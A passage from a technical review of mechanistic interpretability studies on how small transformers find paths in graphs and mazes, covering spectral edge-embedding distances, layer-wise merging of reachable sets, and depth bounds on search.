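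In the learned-position model, additions worked in 35 per cent of cases and removals never did. The failed removals are weak evidence about the feature because their prompts contained more connections than those in training, and the model could not solve such mazes even without an intervention. Additions created mazes with just as many connections but kept the prompt at its usual length, and the model could sometimes solve them. This suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from reading a longer prompt rather than searching a larger maze. Of all the models Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary encoding could handle longer prompts at all.

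### What the causal mask prevents

The trained models in these studies all use a causal mask, so no position can attend to a later one. This explains the low probe score that Brinkmann and colleagues found at source tokens. In the edge A→B, the vector at A can never receive B from the token after it, however many layers the model has. Copying the source forward to the target or the marker avoids the problem.

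The mask matters more when the model has to combine edges, because the model can join two edges at the later one but not at the earlier one. If the prompt lists A→B before B→C, the position of C can attend to A→B and come to hold the whole path from A to C, but the position of B in A→B can't attend to B→C. If the prompt lists the edges in the opposite order, only the position of A→B can hold the whole path.

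An edge listed late can also change the distance between two earlier ones. Suppose an undirected version of the example lists B–C and D–E first and C–D last. The markers of B–C and D–E can't reflect the connection that C–D creates between them. Cohen and colleagues point out that distances between edge vectors therefore can't exactly match distances in the graph. They average their measurements over 100 random orders of each graph.

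The question usually comes after the edge list, so the vectors within the list cannot depend on the start or the goal. What the model computes there has to be useful for any question about the graph. A search aimed at E can begin only at the later positions, but those positions can attend to every edge, so the causal mask does not hurt a model that looks up one step at a time from the end of the prompt. Ma and Sojoudi, however, assume unmasked attention for their deeper models, which extend the reachable sets at the edge positions.

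### Random order and random names

If every prompt listed the edges on the way to the goal first, a model could copy the second token as its first step without reading the graph. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by shuffling the order of the edges, the order of the two nodes within each edge, and the separate list of nodes that follows. They also rename the nodes, so the edge A–B in an undirected version of the running example might move from first place to sixth and become D–G. They shuffle and rename in both training and testing.

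Brinkmann and colleagues also shuffled the edges in training, but they analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model handles other orders similarly, though it may store intermediate results at different positions. The binding step should not depend on edge order, because the source in each edge always comes directly before its target.

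The maze studies shuffle the connections but never rename the cells, so the same two cells are neighbours in every maze. The weights can therefore store the layout of the grid even though the walls change. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found signs of this in the token embeddings, where cells close together on the grid tended to have similar vectors. The chessboard division that Spies and colleagues found also depends on this fixed layout. If the names changed with every graph, an edge could join any two names, so no fixed division of the names into two groups would always separate the ends of an edge.

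## Finding shortest paths by distance between edge embeddings

A two-layer model that uses its first layer to bind edges has only one layer left for finding a path. Yet the two-layer models of Cohen and colleagues find shortest paths in unseen undirected graphs with 99.42 per cent accuracy. Cohen and colleagues propose that these models compare distances between edge embeddings instead of following edges one by one. On this account, the first layer gives similar embeddings to edges that are close together in the graph. The second layer then finds the edge at the current node whose embedding is closest to that of an edge at the goal.

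### What the models learn

Cohen and colleagues drew about 1 million training samples and 500,000 test samples from their graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, spread as evenly as possible over graph sizes and path lengths. Each sample shows one shortest path, even if there are several, and only the path's tokens count towards the loss.

The test graphs are new but no larger than the training graphs. This matters because *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* tested new maps and longer paths separately in its own shortest-path experiments, and found that its models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer paths. Long shortest paths are also special cases in graphs this small. Only one of the 12 million graphs, the chain, has a shortest path through ten nodes, because any extra edge would create a shortcut.

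During training, the models first learned to answer when a single edge joins the start and the goal. Their accuracy on all longer paths then improved at the same time. This is only indirect evidence that the models compare distances, but it fits that explanation better than a search that extends one edge at a time, which might learn paths of three nodes before paths of four.

### The line graph and its eigenvectors

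Cohen and colleagues define a distance between edges using the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph. Two nodes are joined if their original edges share an endpoint. In the undirected running example, AB and BC are neighbours in the line graph because they share B. The whole line graph is a chain of eight nodes: DE, CD, BC, AB, AF, FG, GH, HI.

The next step is to turn this graph into coordinates. Let dᵢ be the number of neighbours of i in the line graph. The normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where i and j are neighbours, and 0 elsewhere. Each eigenvector of this matrix has one entry for every edge of the original graph, and its eigenvalue is the constant by which the matrix multiplies it. If x is an eigenvector whose squared entries add up to 1, its eigenvalue is

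Σ (xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ)², summed over all neighbouring pairs i, j.

A small eigenvalue therefore means that the eigenvector's entries, after division by √dᵢ, change little between neighbours. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector is useless for navigation because its entries are proportional to √dᵢ, so they depend only on how many neighbours each edge has. The eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, varies as gradually as possible from one part of the graph to another. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues add finer detail.

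For the chain of eight, if m counts the edges from 0 at DE to 7 at HI, the entries of the k-th eigenvector after the useless one are √dₘ · cos(πkm/7). The two end edges have one neighbour and the others have two, which gives these values:

| Eigenvector | DE | CD | BC | AB | AF | FG | GH | HI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.88 | −1.27 | −1.00 |
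| Second | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.31 | −1.27 | −1.27 | −0.31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The first eigenvector separates the two branches. The second separates the middle of the chain from its ends.

### Heads and embeddings in the trained models

The second-layer heads that look up edges at the current node or the goal spread their attention more widely when the path has fewer than four nodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest the model may use a simpler method for these paths, such as a lookup when an edge joins the start and the goal.

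They then examined the vectors at the edge markers after the first layer, which are what these heads read. For each of 10,000 test graphs, they proceeded as follows:

1. Shuffle the edges and rename the nodes in 100 different ways, and run the model on each version.
2. Reduce the edge vectors in each version to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of edges in each version, and average each distance over the 100 versions.
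4. Measure the corresponding distances between the edges' eigenvector entries, and compare the two sets.

The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances peaked at 0.928 for the model with one head, 0.907 with two and 0.909 with four. All three peaks occurred with four principal components and four eigenvectors. For the four-head model, Cohen and colleagues also plotted individual pairs of edges from 100 graphs and found a correlation of 0.92.

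### Spectral Line Navigation

From these observations, Cohen and colleagues built an algorithm that runs without the neural network. They call it Spectral Line Navigation, or SLN:

1. Use an edge's entries in the first k eigenvectors, leaving out the useless one, as its coordinates.
2. At the current node, measure the straight-line distance from each of its edges to each edge at the goal.
3. Find the closest pair, and move along the pair's edge at the current node.
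4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the current node is the goal.

In the running example, DE is the only edge at goal E. The table shows how far each available edge is from DE, with the edge that leads towards E listed first.

| Current node | Edges | Distances with one eigenvector | Distances with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AF | 0.69, 1.31 | 2.38, 2.63 |
| B | BC, AB | 0.12, 0.69 | 1.32, 2.38 |
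| C | CD, BC | 0.27, 0.12 | 0.30, 1.32 |
| D | DE, CD | 0, 0.27 | 0, 0.30 |

With one eigenvector, SLN makes the difficult choice at A correctly but turns back at C and then moves between B and C forever. The normalisation causes this error. DE has only one neighbour, so its entry is smaller than CD's and happens to lie closer to BC's. Dividing each entry by √dᵢ would give 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for DE, CD, BC and AB, which puts the edges in the right order. Adding the second eigenvector also fixes the error and lets SLN follow the whole path to E.

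Using more eigenvectors does not always help. With three or four, AF is closer to DE (2.63) than AB is (3.03), so SLN starts down the wrong branch. The third eigenvector changes sign three times along the chain and gives DE and AF similar values, although they are four steps apart. If all eight eigenvectors were included at unit length, all pairs of edges would be equally far apart, so the distances would contain no information about the graph. From I to E, no value of k works, because SLN always turns back along the way.

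SLN nevertheless found shortest paths for 99.32 per cent of the test set. One eigenvector was enough for roughly 80 per cent of the graphs. Cohen and colleagues increased k for the others, apparently graph by graph until SLN succeeded, which requires knowing the correct answer. The result therefore shows that a suitable k nearly always exists, but SLN could be less accurate with the same k for every graph.

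The trained models may avoid some of SLN's errors. Their current-node head attends less to the edge that leads back to the previous node, which Cohen and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid returning. SLN has no such rule. With one, it would solve the running example using a single eigenvector, because a path on a chain can go wrong only at the first step or by turning back.

An older spectral method, from Steinerberger's *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem* (2020), always reaches the goal. It deletes the goal's row and column from the unnormalised Laplacian of the original graph and takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This gives every other node a positive value, and the goal counts as 0. Every node except the goal has a neighbour with a lower value, so always moving to the neighbour with the lowest value leads to the goal, often by a shortest path. For goal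 E, the values are 0.18 at D, 0.36 at C, 0.53 at B, 0.67 at A and 0.80 at F, so the method moves from A to B and then to E. But the eigenvector has to be recomputed for each goal. The models of Cohen and colleagues could not store such values at the edge markers, because the markers come before the goal in the prompt.

### Where the models fail

The hardest graphs had many paths only slightly longer than the shortest one. Cohen and colleagues looked at samples in which the model gave the shortest paths a total probability below 80 per cent. From the model's ten most probable paths, they took those that were too long and calculated how many extra nodes they had on average. Failures became more common as this average approached one, the smallest possible value. Models with more heads did better.

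Longer paths were not necessarily harder to find. The one-head model did worst on paths of six nodes, and even there it gave the shortest paths a probability above 0.95 in nearly all cases. This is expected if the model compares distances, but the small size of the graphs could also explain it. A shortest path that uses most of a graph's nodes leaves few nodes for alternative routes, so the longest paths may be easier for any method.

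Near-ties are a plausible weakness of SLN in particular, because its distances reflect how the whole graph is connected as well as the length of the shortest route. However, any approximate method would have trouble with near-ties. Knowing whether SLN and the models fail on the same graphs would be more informative, but Cohen and colleagues compare only overall accuracy.

SLN does not explain why the models give probability to several shortest paths. When a pair of nodes had between two and seven shortest paths, the models usually gave one of them more than half of the probability and spread much of the rest over the others. SLN always picks the closest edge, so it produces a single path unless two distances are exactly equal. A model could turn distances into probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues do not test whether the less likely paths have larger distances.

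### Do the models use these distances?

The evidence does not fully support Cohen and colleagues' claim that the models' algorithm "can be interpreted completely". An algorithm that solves the same task almost perfectly is not necessarily the one the model uses, because any good path-finding algorithm would have similar accuracy.

The match between the embeddings and the eigenvectors also has limits. Averaging over 100 versions removes the effects of edge order, but the model has to answer from a single prompt, whose distances may be much less accurate. The correlation of 0.92 combines pairs of edges from different graphs, so differences in graph size may account for part of it. The match was weakest in the eight-head model, which needed seven eigenvectors and 20 principal components to reach 0.826. Yet accuracy rose with the number of heads. If the models relied on these distances, one might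 expect the more accurate model to match them at least as well.

Cohen and colleagues also do not trace how the model compares edges. An attention head returns a weighted average, so when a node has several edges, the second layer has to recover from this average which edge is closest to the goal. The model with one head per layer cannot have separate heads for the current node and the goal, but it still solves the task and has the highest similarity, 0.928.

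Binding the edges could also produce much of the match by itself. Suppose the first layer only added the vectors of each edge's two node names, and the vectors for different names were perpendicular and of length 1. The inner product of two different edges' embeddings would then be 1 if the edges shared a node and 0 otherwise. The table of these products would be the line graph's adjacency matrix with 2s on the diagonal, which do not change the eigenvectors. The principal components would therefore resemble the line graph's spectrum even if the model had computed no distances. In the running example, the first principal component has entries proportional to 0.64, 0.98, 0.87 and 0.34 for DE, CD, BC and AB, and their negatives on the other branch. Its cosine similarity with the first eigenvector is 0.99.

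But names alone would not be enough to choose the path. Neither AB nor AF shares a node with DE, so their full embeddings would be equally far from DE's. The graded distances appear only after projecting onto the principal components, which differ for every graph, while the model's weights are fixed. The binding explanation can therefore account for part of the correlation but not for the models' success on longer paths. Cohen and colleagues do not report a comparison between the trained embeddings and ones made from names alone, which would show how much of the correlation remains to be explained.

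A similar dispute has arisen over a large pretrained language model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave it random walks on a graph whose nodes were unrelated words, and it learned to predict valid next words. As the prompt grew longer, the model's vectors for words that were neighbours in the graph moved closer together, until the main principal components of the vectors looked like a map of the graph. This happened shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and they concluded that the new arrangement lets the model do the task.

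*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. A model can predict valid words by finding earlier occurrences of the current word and copying what followed them. Some of the heads involved mix each word's vector with the previous word's, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Arditi showed that one round of this mixing turns random vectors into a recognisable map of a four-by-four grid. Switching off the 32 heads that do most of the copying reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the map remained, so a readable map was not enough for good predictions.

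Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, intervened on the same model with walks on a grid and on a ring. They replaced the vector at the last position of a ring prompt with the one from a grid prompt. In late layers, this almost completely switched the model's preference to the grid's neighbours. A weaker intervention, adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors, closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the two preferences. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and also represents the graph's structure. But in late layers the last position may already contain the answer, which the model could have obtained by copying, so the first result is weak evidence about whether the model used its representation of the graph to produce that answer.

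Later work on models trained for shortest paths has not settled the question either. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) traced which internal features contributed to five-layer models' answers. In one example, a model finding the path 4, 5, 7 combined the edges 4–5 and 5–7 to predict node 5. In sparser graphs, the models gathered many of the relevant edges in the first two layers, while in denser graphs they relied more on the third. This looks more like joining edges than comparing distances. However, two edges that share a node are also neighbours in the line graph, so such a short path fits both explanations. Dai and colleagues also took their graphs from one larger graph, which the models partly memorised, whereas Cohen and colleagues' models had to rely on the prompt.

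Researchers could test Cohen and colleagues' explanation directly by intervening on the models. In the running example, they could move the embedding at AF's marker closer to DE's along the directions that match the line graph's eigenvectors, while leaving the information about A and F unchanged. If the model compares distances, its first step from A towards E should change from B to F.

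## Merging sets of reachable nodes layer by layer

A model with more than two layers can search in stages, and the six-layer model in Saparov and colleagues' *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* seems to do this. They propose that the vector for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from that node, and that each layer merges these sets into larger ones. They call the algorithm exponential path-merging because the number of steps a set covers can double with each layer.

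### From one step to four

A round of merging works as follows:

1. The vector for a node holds a set of nodes reachable from it. Before the first layer, this is only the node itself.
2. Attention finds a vector for a node on the boundary of that set.
3. The layer copies the set held there and adds it to the existing one.

This happens at every node in the same layer, so all the sets grow together, including those that have no bearing on the question.

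In the prompt, a node has a separate vector for each edge it appears in. The table follows the first node of five edges in the running example, assuming that every merge is as large as possible.

| Vector | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in A→B | A B | A B C | A B C D E |
| B in B→C | B C | B C D | B C D E |
| C in C→D | C D | C D E | C D E |
| D in D→E | D E | D E | D E |
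| A in A→F | A F | A F G | A F G H I |

Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge, so A's set reaches one step, to B. In layer 2, the set for A in A→B merges with the set for B in B→C and reaches C. By layer 3, C's set already covers two more steps, so merging it extends A's reach from 2 steps to 4, which adds E. Repeatedly squaring the adjacency matrix, with 1s on its diagonal, gives the same sequence of 1, 2 and 4 steps.

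The separate vectors for A matter because a single set would contain all nine nodes after three layers and show only that A can reach E. With two sets, the model can determine that the route to E starts along A→B. It still needs some record that B comes directly after A, because a set has no order. Ma and Sojoudi avoid this problem in a hand-built model whose sets also double in reach with each layer. Each edge has one set for its source and another for its target, so the model can check directly whether the target leads to the goal.

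The algorithm also works in reverse, with each vector holding the nodes that can reach its own node. E's set then grows from {D, E} to {C, D, E} to {A, B, C, D, E}, which is row E of *R*. Only one of A's two neighbours, B, is in that set. Saparov and colleagues allow for either direction in their analysis.

The algorithm that Brinkmann and colleagues found on trees does not use this doubling. The last position climbs from the goal by one edge per layer, up to five edges in six layers, and uses segments from other positions only when the path is longer.

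### Matching by name and by position

An attention head has to recognise which vector to copy from, and Saparov and colleagues look for two ways it could do this. In one, which they call token-matching, the head attends from one set of nodes to another that shares a node name with it. For example, {A, B} and {B, C} share B, so the head can copy from the vector that continues A's path.

In position-based matching, the head matches a node already in the set to a node one step away. The two ends of an edge are always adjacent in the prompt, so a head that has the position of B in B→C can find C without using C's name.

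### A model designed for inspection

The model reads a prompt of 128 tokens, which has room for 41 edges and the question. Each edge takes three tokens (a marker, the source and the target), and the question takes five (a marker, the start, the goal, another marker and the start again). The running example takes up 29 tokens. The model gives its answer, the next node, at the last token.

Several features make the model easier to analyse:

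- Its embeddings are one-hot, and the name and position coordinates sit side by side instead of being added together, so researchers can change one without disturbing the other.
- Each of the six layers has a single attention head, and therefore a single table of attention weights.
- There is no causal mask, so sets can grow at any position regardless of the order of the edges.

Saparov and colleagues give the width as 16. This presumably excludes the coordinates for names and positions, since one-hot vectors for 128 positions need 128 coordinates.

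### Reconstructing the computation

For each prompt separately, the analysis identifies which attention operations led to the model's answer. An operation is a single entry in a layer's attention table, through which one position receives information from another.

1. **Run the model.** Record all activations, attention weights and logits.
2. **Find the important operations in the last layer.** For each position that the last token can attend to, set the attention weight to zero and measure how far the logit of the model's answer falls. Then restore the weight and raise it to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the logit by more than α = 0.4, the operation is important.
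3. **Find the important operations in earlier layers.** Change each weight in the same two ways. An operation is important if this shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer attention weight by more than √d/20, or lowers the answer's logit by more than α.
4. **Find out what each operation depends on.** Replace each node name with an unused one, and set each position's embedding to zero, one at a time. If this changes the attention score by more than √d/10 in the direction that weakens the operation, the operation depends on that name or position.
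5. **Connect the operations.** Working up from the first layer, keep each operation whose inputs are already accounted for. Then discard any that do not lead to the answer through other such operations.

A drop of 0.4 in the logit reduces the odds of the answer by about a third. If d is 16, the other two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4. Saparov and colleagues raise a weight as well as removing it because they found layers in which a token attends strongly to every position except one, and the information comes from that one position. If step 2 finds nothing above the threshold, they use the operations that lower the logit most.

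Step 4 changes the query and the key separately. Suppose that in layer 2, A in A→B attends to B in B→C because both vectors contain the name B. Replacing B everywhere might not change the score, because the two new names would still match. Replacing B in only the query or only the key breaks the match, while replacing F makes no difference. The attention weights of earlier layers stay fixed during this test so that any change comes from the operation itself.

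In step 5, a vector initially "explainably contains" its own name and position. When an operation depends only on features that the two vectors explainably contain, the receiving vector then explainably contains the features of both. In the example, the merge in layer 2 is explainable only if an explainable operation in layer 1 already brought B to A. These operations form a tree that leads from individual tokens in the prompt to the answer.

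### How often the algorithm appears

Saparov and colleagues then sort the operations in each tree, keeping only those that merge paths and those that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. An input counts as explained if every node on the path from start to goal has an unbroken chain of merges leading from its token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer. In the running example, A, B, C, D and E would all need such a chain.

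The test used 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19 and 100 ordinary random graphs. For the model trained on every lookahead up to 20, the method explained between 92 and 99 per cent of the inputs in each group. For an untrained model, it explained 5 per cent of the random graphs, 5 per cent of the inputs with lookahead 1, and none of the others.

But the method can also explain inputs that the model answers incorrectly. A model trained only on ordinary random graphs answered 26 per cent of lookahead-5 problems correctly, yet the method explained 88 per cent of its inputs at that lookahead. Unless the two test samples differed greatly, most of the explained inputs had wrong answers. In those cases, information about the right path reached the last token, but the model still chose another node. The criterion checks only that this information arrives, not that the model can distinguish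 the right branch from the others, whose nodes may also have reached the last token.

### Merges smaller than they could be

Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the running example, C also appears as the target of B→C, and after two layers the vector at that position may hold only {C, D}. If A in A→B copies from that vector in layer 3, A's horizon grows from 2 to 3 instead of 4, and it needs a fourth layer to reach E.

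A six-layer model doesn't need every merge to be maximal. If its sets covered one step after the first layer and doubled with each later layer, they would cover 32 steps after the sixth, which is more than any graph in the experiment requires. Merging the larger set would therefore do little to reduce the training loss. In the model trained on every lookahead, between 69 and 86 per cent of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead.

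Saparov and colleagues use this to explain a limit they found in another model, which they trained only on lookaheads up to 12. It also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond that. They think the model learned merges only slightly larger than its training problems required. A model that always made maximal merges would not have had this limit at 15 or 16.

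The table compares the two models, with all values in per cent.

| Lookahead | Trained to 20: correct | Explained | Maximal merges | Trained to 12: correct | Explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99 | 97 | 81 | 100 | 99 | 74 |
| 14 | 99 | 96 | 82 | 96 | 97 | 78 |
| 16 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 67 | 92 | 79 |
| 19 | 98 | 92 | 86 | 50 | 84 | 78 |

The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 is nearly always right at lookahead 14 and does no better than guessing between two branches at lookahead 19, but its share of maximal merges is about the same at both. If its sets stopped short of the goal, some nodes on the path should fail to reach the last token. Yet 84 per cent of the inputs at lookahead 19 still count as explained, so the model probably answered at least a third of the inputs wrongly even though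 they counted as explained.

An average over all merges could hide a few small ones at critical points on the path. Or the last token might collect one set extending forward from the start and another extending backward from the goal, without linking them as parts of the same path. Measuring how many steps each set covers on the problems the model gets wrong would show whether either of these causes the errors.

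### What the reconstruction leaves out

Unlike the first five steps of the method, counting explained inputs requires assuming a particular algorithm, because Saparov and colleagues fixed the two categories of operation in advance. An input can count as explained even if operations they discarded influenced the answer as much as the merges did.

Some correct answers also fall outside the categories. The model trained to lookahead 12 solved essentially all problems with lookahead 1, but the method explained only 76 per cent of them. For the rest, the model may have used a simpler method. When the goal is a neighbour of the start, for example, it only has to find the edge that joins them.

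The reconstruction follows attention and does not analyse what the feed-forward parts compute. Those parts could be largely responsible for picking B out of the nodes that have arrived at the last token.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their proposed algorithm more strictly by replacing a head's output on one tree with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance from the goal. If the head only retrieves that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance. A similar test of path merging could replace the vector of A in A→B after layer 3 with one from a graph in which A reaches the same nodes along different edges. If later layers use only the set of reachable nodes, they should respond in the same way.

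It is also uncertain how far the finding extends to other architectures. A causal mask would prevent the sets from growing at every position as they do in the table for the running example. Saparov and colleagues trained models with a causal mask and rotary position encoding to study how performance changes with size, but the reconstruction results come from the models designed for inspection. Extending those results to large models would take a lot of computation, because the number of attention weights to test grows with the square of the prompt's length and is already 98,304 for a single prompt in the six-layer model.

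### Merging and memorising in decoder-only models

Dai and colleagues looked for a common mechanism in decoder-only models, which do have a causal mask. They used circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It replaces the feed-forward parts of a model with more interpretable units, only a few of which are active at a time, and traces how these units contribute to an answer while the attention weights stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that circuit tracing therefore shows which information moved between positions but not why, a question that step 4 of Saparov and colleagues' method addresses.

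Dai and colleagues report two mechanisms. In the first, token merging, the model combines tokens over successive layers into the parts of the graph that matter for the answer. They found it with ordinary paths, in graphs whose nodes carry extra labels, and in a task where the model must find every triangle in a graph. In the labelled graphs, 222 of the 264 merges that covered a whole edge happened in layer 3, and none happened later.

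As in path merging, the models collect separate edges and combine them inside the network before they answer. But the path that Dai and colleagues trace in detail has only two edges, so a single merge is enough to find it. Their prompts for the path task contain at most ten nodes. For the wider data, they measure the share of traced tokens that are relevant to the answer. This measure does not show whether those tokens form a set of reachable nodes or whether such sets double in reach.

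The other mechanism, structural memorisation, has no counterpart in Saparov and colleagues' analysis. When Dai and colleagues gave a trained model a single node name and no graph, it could identify that node's neighbours in the larger graph they had drawn all the prompts from. At width 192, the embedding layer alone captured all the neighbours, while at width 96 the information was spread more evenly across the layers.

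Memorised edges also affected the answers. With a larger graph of ten nodes, the models learned to find paths in the whole graph early in training, and only gradually learned to keep to the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, some of their paths consisted of edges from the larger graph that were not in the prompt. For instance, a model asked for a path from A to E might go through a node J that exists only in the larger graph. Saparov and colleagues' models could not do this, because the node names change with every prompt. Memorisation is compatible with path merging but makes it harder to isolate, since a model that has memorised the edge from 5 to 7 can rely less on finding it in the prompt.

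*GraphGhost* (2025) applies circuit tracing to another five-layer model and concludes that path-finding depends on associations between tokens rather than an explicit logical structure. On a two-edge path, token association is hard to distinguish from path merging, because joining 4–5 to 5–7 through their shared 5 fits both descriptions. A clearer test would need longer paths, on which the model has to join segments it assembled in earlier layers.

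## How far a model of given depth can search

In path merging, the sets of reachable nodes can cover twice as many steps after each layer. Other ways of combining sets grow more slowly or faster. To compare them, let *M* be the adjacency matrix with 1s on its diagonal. Suppose the vector for each node holds its row of *M*ᵐ, which marks the nodes within m steps. An attention layer multiplies a table of attention scores by the vectors it copies, so the result depends on which nodes attend to which:

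- If each node attends only to its neighbours, the layer computes *M* × *M*ᵐ = *M*ᵐ⁺¹, and the reach grows by one step.
- If each node attends to every node in its own set, the layer computes *M*ᵐ × *M*ᵐ = *M*²ᵐ, and the reach doubles.
- If each node attends to every node whose set overlaps its own, the layer computes *M*ᵐ × *M*ᵐ × *M*ᵐ = *M*³ᵐ, and the reach triples.

The model in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) attends only along edges, so the number of layers it needs is proportional to the power of the adjacency matrix it computes. Search distance grows exponentially with depth when each layer joins sets of nodes that earlier layers have already enlarged. If those sets reach m steps and a layer joins k such stretches end to end, the new sets reach km steps, so the base of the exponential is k.

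Tripling by overlap works directly only in undirected graphs. In the directed running example, B and D can both reach E, so their sets of reachable nodes overlap, but D cannot reach B. To triple its reach in a directed graph, a model would also have to store the set of nodes that can reach each node, and match these sets against the sets of nodes that each node can reach.

### Multiplying three copies of the matrix

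Ye and colleagues prove that tripling is possible in a simplified model called the Disentangled Transformer. It has one position per node and no feed-forward part. The vector for each node starts with two blocks, its row of the identity matrix I, which identifies the node, and its row of *M*. Each layer appends its result to the vector instead of adding it, so the width doubles with every layer and earlier results stay intact. If h is the table of all these vectors, with one row per node, the layer appends

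(1/n) ReLU(hWhᵀ)h,

where W is the only matrix the layer learns and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The table h appears three times because it supplies the queries, the keys and the values. After the last layer, the model adds up all the n-by-n blocks of h and treats two nodes as connected if their total is positive.

Setting every W to the identity matrix is enough. The first layer receives h₀ = [I, *M*], and *M* is symmetric in an undirected graph, so

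h₀h₀ᵀ = I + *M*²

h₀h₀ᵀh₀ = [I + *M*², *M* + *M*³].

The highest power is now 3. If the input to a later layer has a block containing *M*ᵐ, its output has one containing *M*²ᵐ*M*ᵐ = *M*³ᵐ. The highest power is 9 after two layers, 27 after three, and 3ᴸ after L. No term is negative, so terms can't cancel each other, and nodes in different components score exactly zero at every layer. The model is therefore correct on every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ, however many nodes it has.

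In the undirected running example, row A of *M* has 1s under A, B and F, and row C has 1s under B, C and D. These rows overlap at B, so in the first layer A attends to C and copies D from it. Row D has 1s under C, D and E, which do not overlap with row A, so A does not receive E. The one-layer model gives the pair A–D a total of 1/9 and the pair A–E a total of 0. It misses the connection between A and E because they are four steps apart.

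A model with two layers can reach nine steps, enough for every pair in the example, including E and I, which are eight steps apart. The total for E and I is only about 0.0015, but any positive total means that the two are connected.

### Why the reach stops at 3ᴸ

Ye and colleagues also prove an upper bound for models whose W matrices have no negative entries. Every such model with L layers makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, provided the graph can have at least (7/3)·3ᴸ + 2 nodes. For one layer, the minimum is nine nodes, the size of the running example. They call 3ᴸ the model's capacity.

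The proof considers two kinds of model. The first gives a positive attention score to two nodes in different components of some graph. Since nothing in the model is negative, no later step can cancel this score, and the model wrongly reports that the nodes are connected. The error depends on at most 4·3ᴸ⁻¹ nodes. The proof keeps the edges that cause the error and joins unused nodes into a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 edges. The resulting graph has the required diameter, and the model makes the same error on it.

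The other kind of model never makes this mistake on any graph. When it runs on a graph without edges, each column of h has a positive entry for only one node, and the column belongs to that node. In a graph with edges, other nodes can gain positive entries in the column too. Suppose that before a layer, all nodes with positive entries in a column are within m steps of the node it belongs to. For node i to gain a positive entry in a column of node j, it must attend to a node k that already has one, so k is within m steps of j. Node i can attend to k only if both have positive entries in columns that belong to some common node, so each is within m steps of that node. This puts i within 3m steps of j. The limit can at most triple in each layer, so two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart still score zero after L layers.

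The proof does not apply to models with negative weights, because they could cancel false connections. Such models might therefore search farther than the bound. The bound also applies only to models that must be correct on every graph. A model tested only on the undirected running example could succeed without searching by calling every pair connected.

By another theorem, a model must work much like the identity construction if it has nonnegative weights, treats all nodes alike, and marks exactly the pairs within the full reach of 3ᴸ steps on every graph. In each layer, W + Wᵀ must consist of n-by-n blocks that are multiples of the identity matrix, apart from weights that never affect the output.

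### Looking ahead before each move

The deeper models that Ma and Sojoudi construct use their layers to improve a depth-first search on directed graphs. Before each move, the model checks whether the goal is close enough to any unvisited neighbour of the current node. If so, it moves to the first such neighbour in a fixed order. Otherwise it continues with an ordinary depth-first search. A model with k layers, where k is at least 3, uses them as follows:

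1. The first layer binds the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to where later layers need it.
2. The second layer collects neighbours, so that each edge has one set of nodes within a step of its source and another of nodes within a step of its target.
3. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the reach of both sets. It matches the nodes in a set to the sources of other edges and copies the sets stored there.
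4. The last layer checks which unvisited neighbours have the goal in their sets, and chooses the move.

The sets cover 2ᵏ⁻³ steps from each neighbour, and moving to the neighbour takes one more, so a model with k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead. A three-layer model has no doubling layers, so it can look two steps ahead.

Suppose the directed running example has start A and goal I, and the fixed order is alphabetical. F is three steps from I. A five-layer model's sets cover four steps, so it goes straight to F and writes A F G H I. A four-layer model's sets cover only two steps, so it falls back on the ordinary search. It tries B first, has to backtrack, and writes the longer but also correct answer A B C D E D C B A F G H I.

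A model that looks further ahead may still miss the shortest path, because it takes the first suitable neighbour rather than the one closest to the goal. If the goal is further away than the model can look ahead, the search can also take as long as an ordinary search.

The table compares how many steps each method can cover. The path-merging column assumes that every merge is as large as possible.

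| Layers | One step per layer | Path merging, 2ᴸ⁻¹ | Look-ahead search, 1 + 2ᴸ⁻³ | Matrix powering, 3ᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 81 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 243 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 | 9 | 729 |

Part of the difference comes from the input, since only the two doubling methods have to bind edges before searching. The look-ahead search also uses its last layer only to choose a move.

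### Depth grows with the logarithm of the distance

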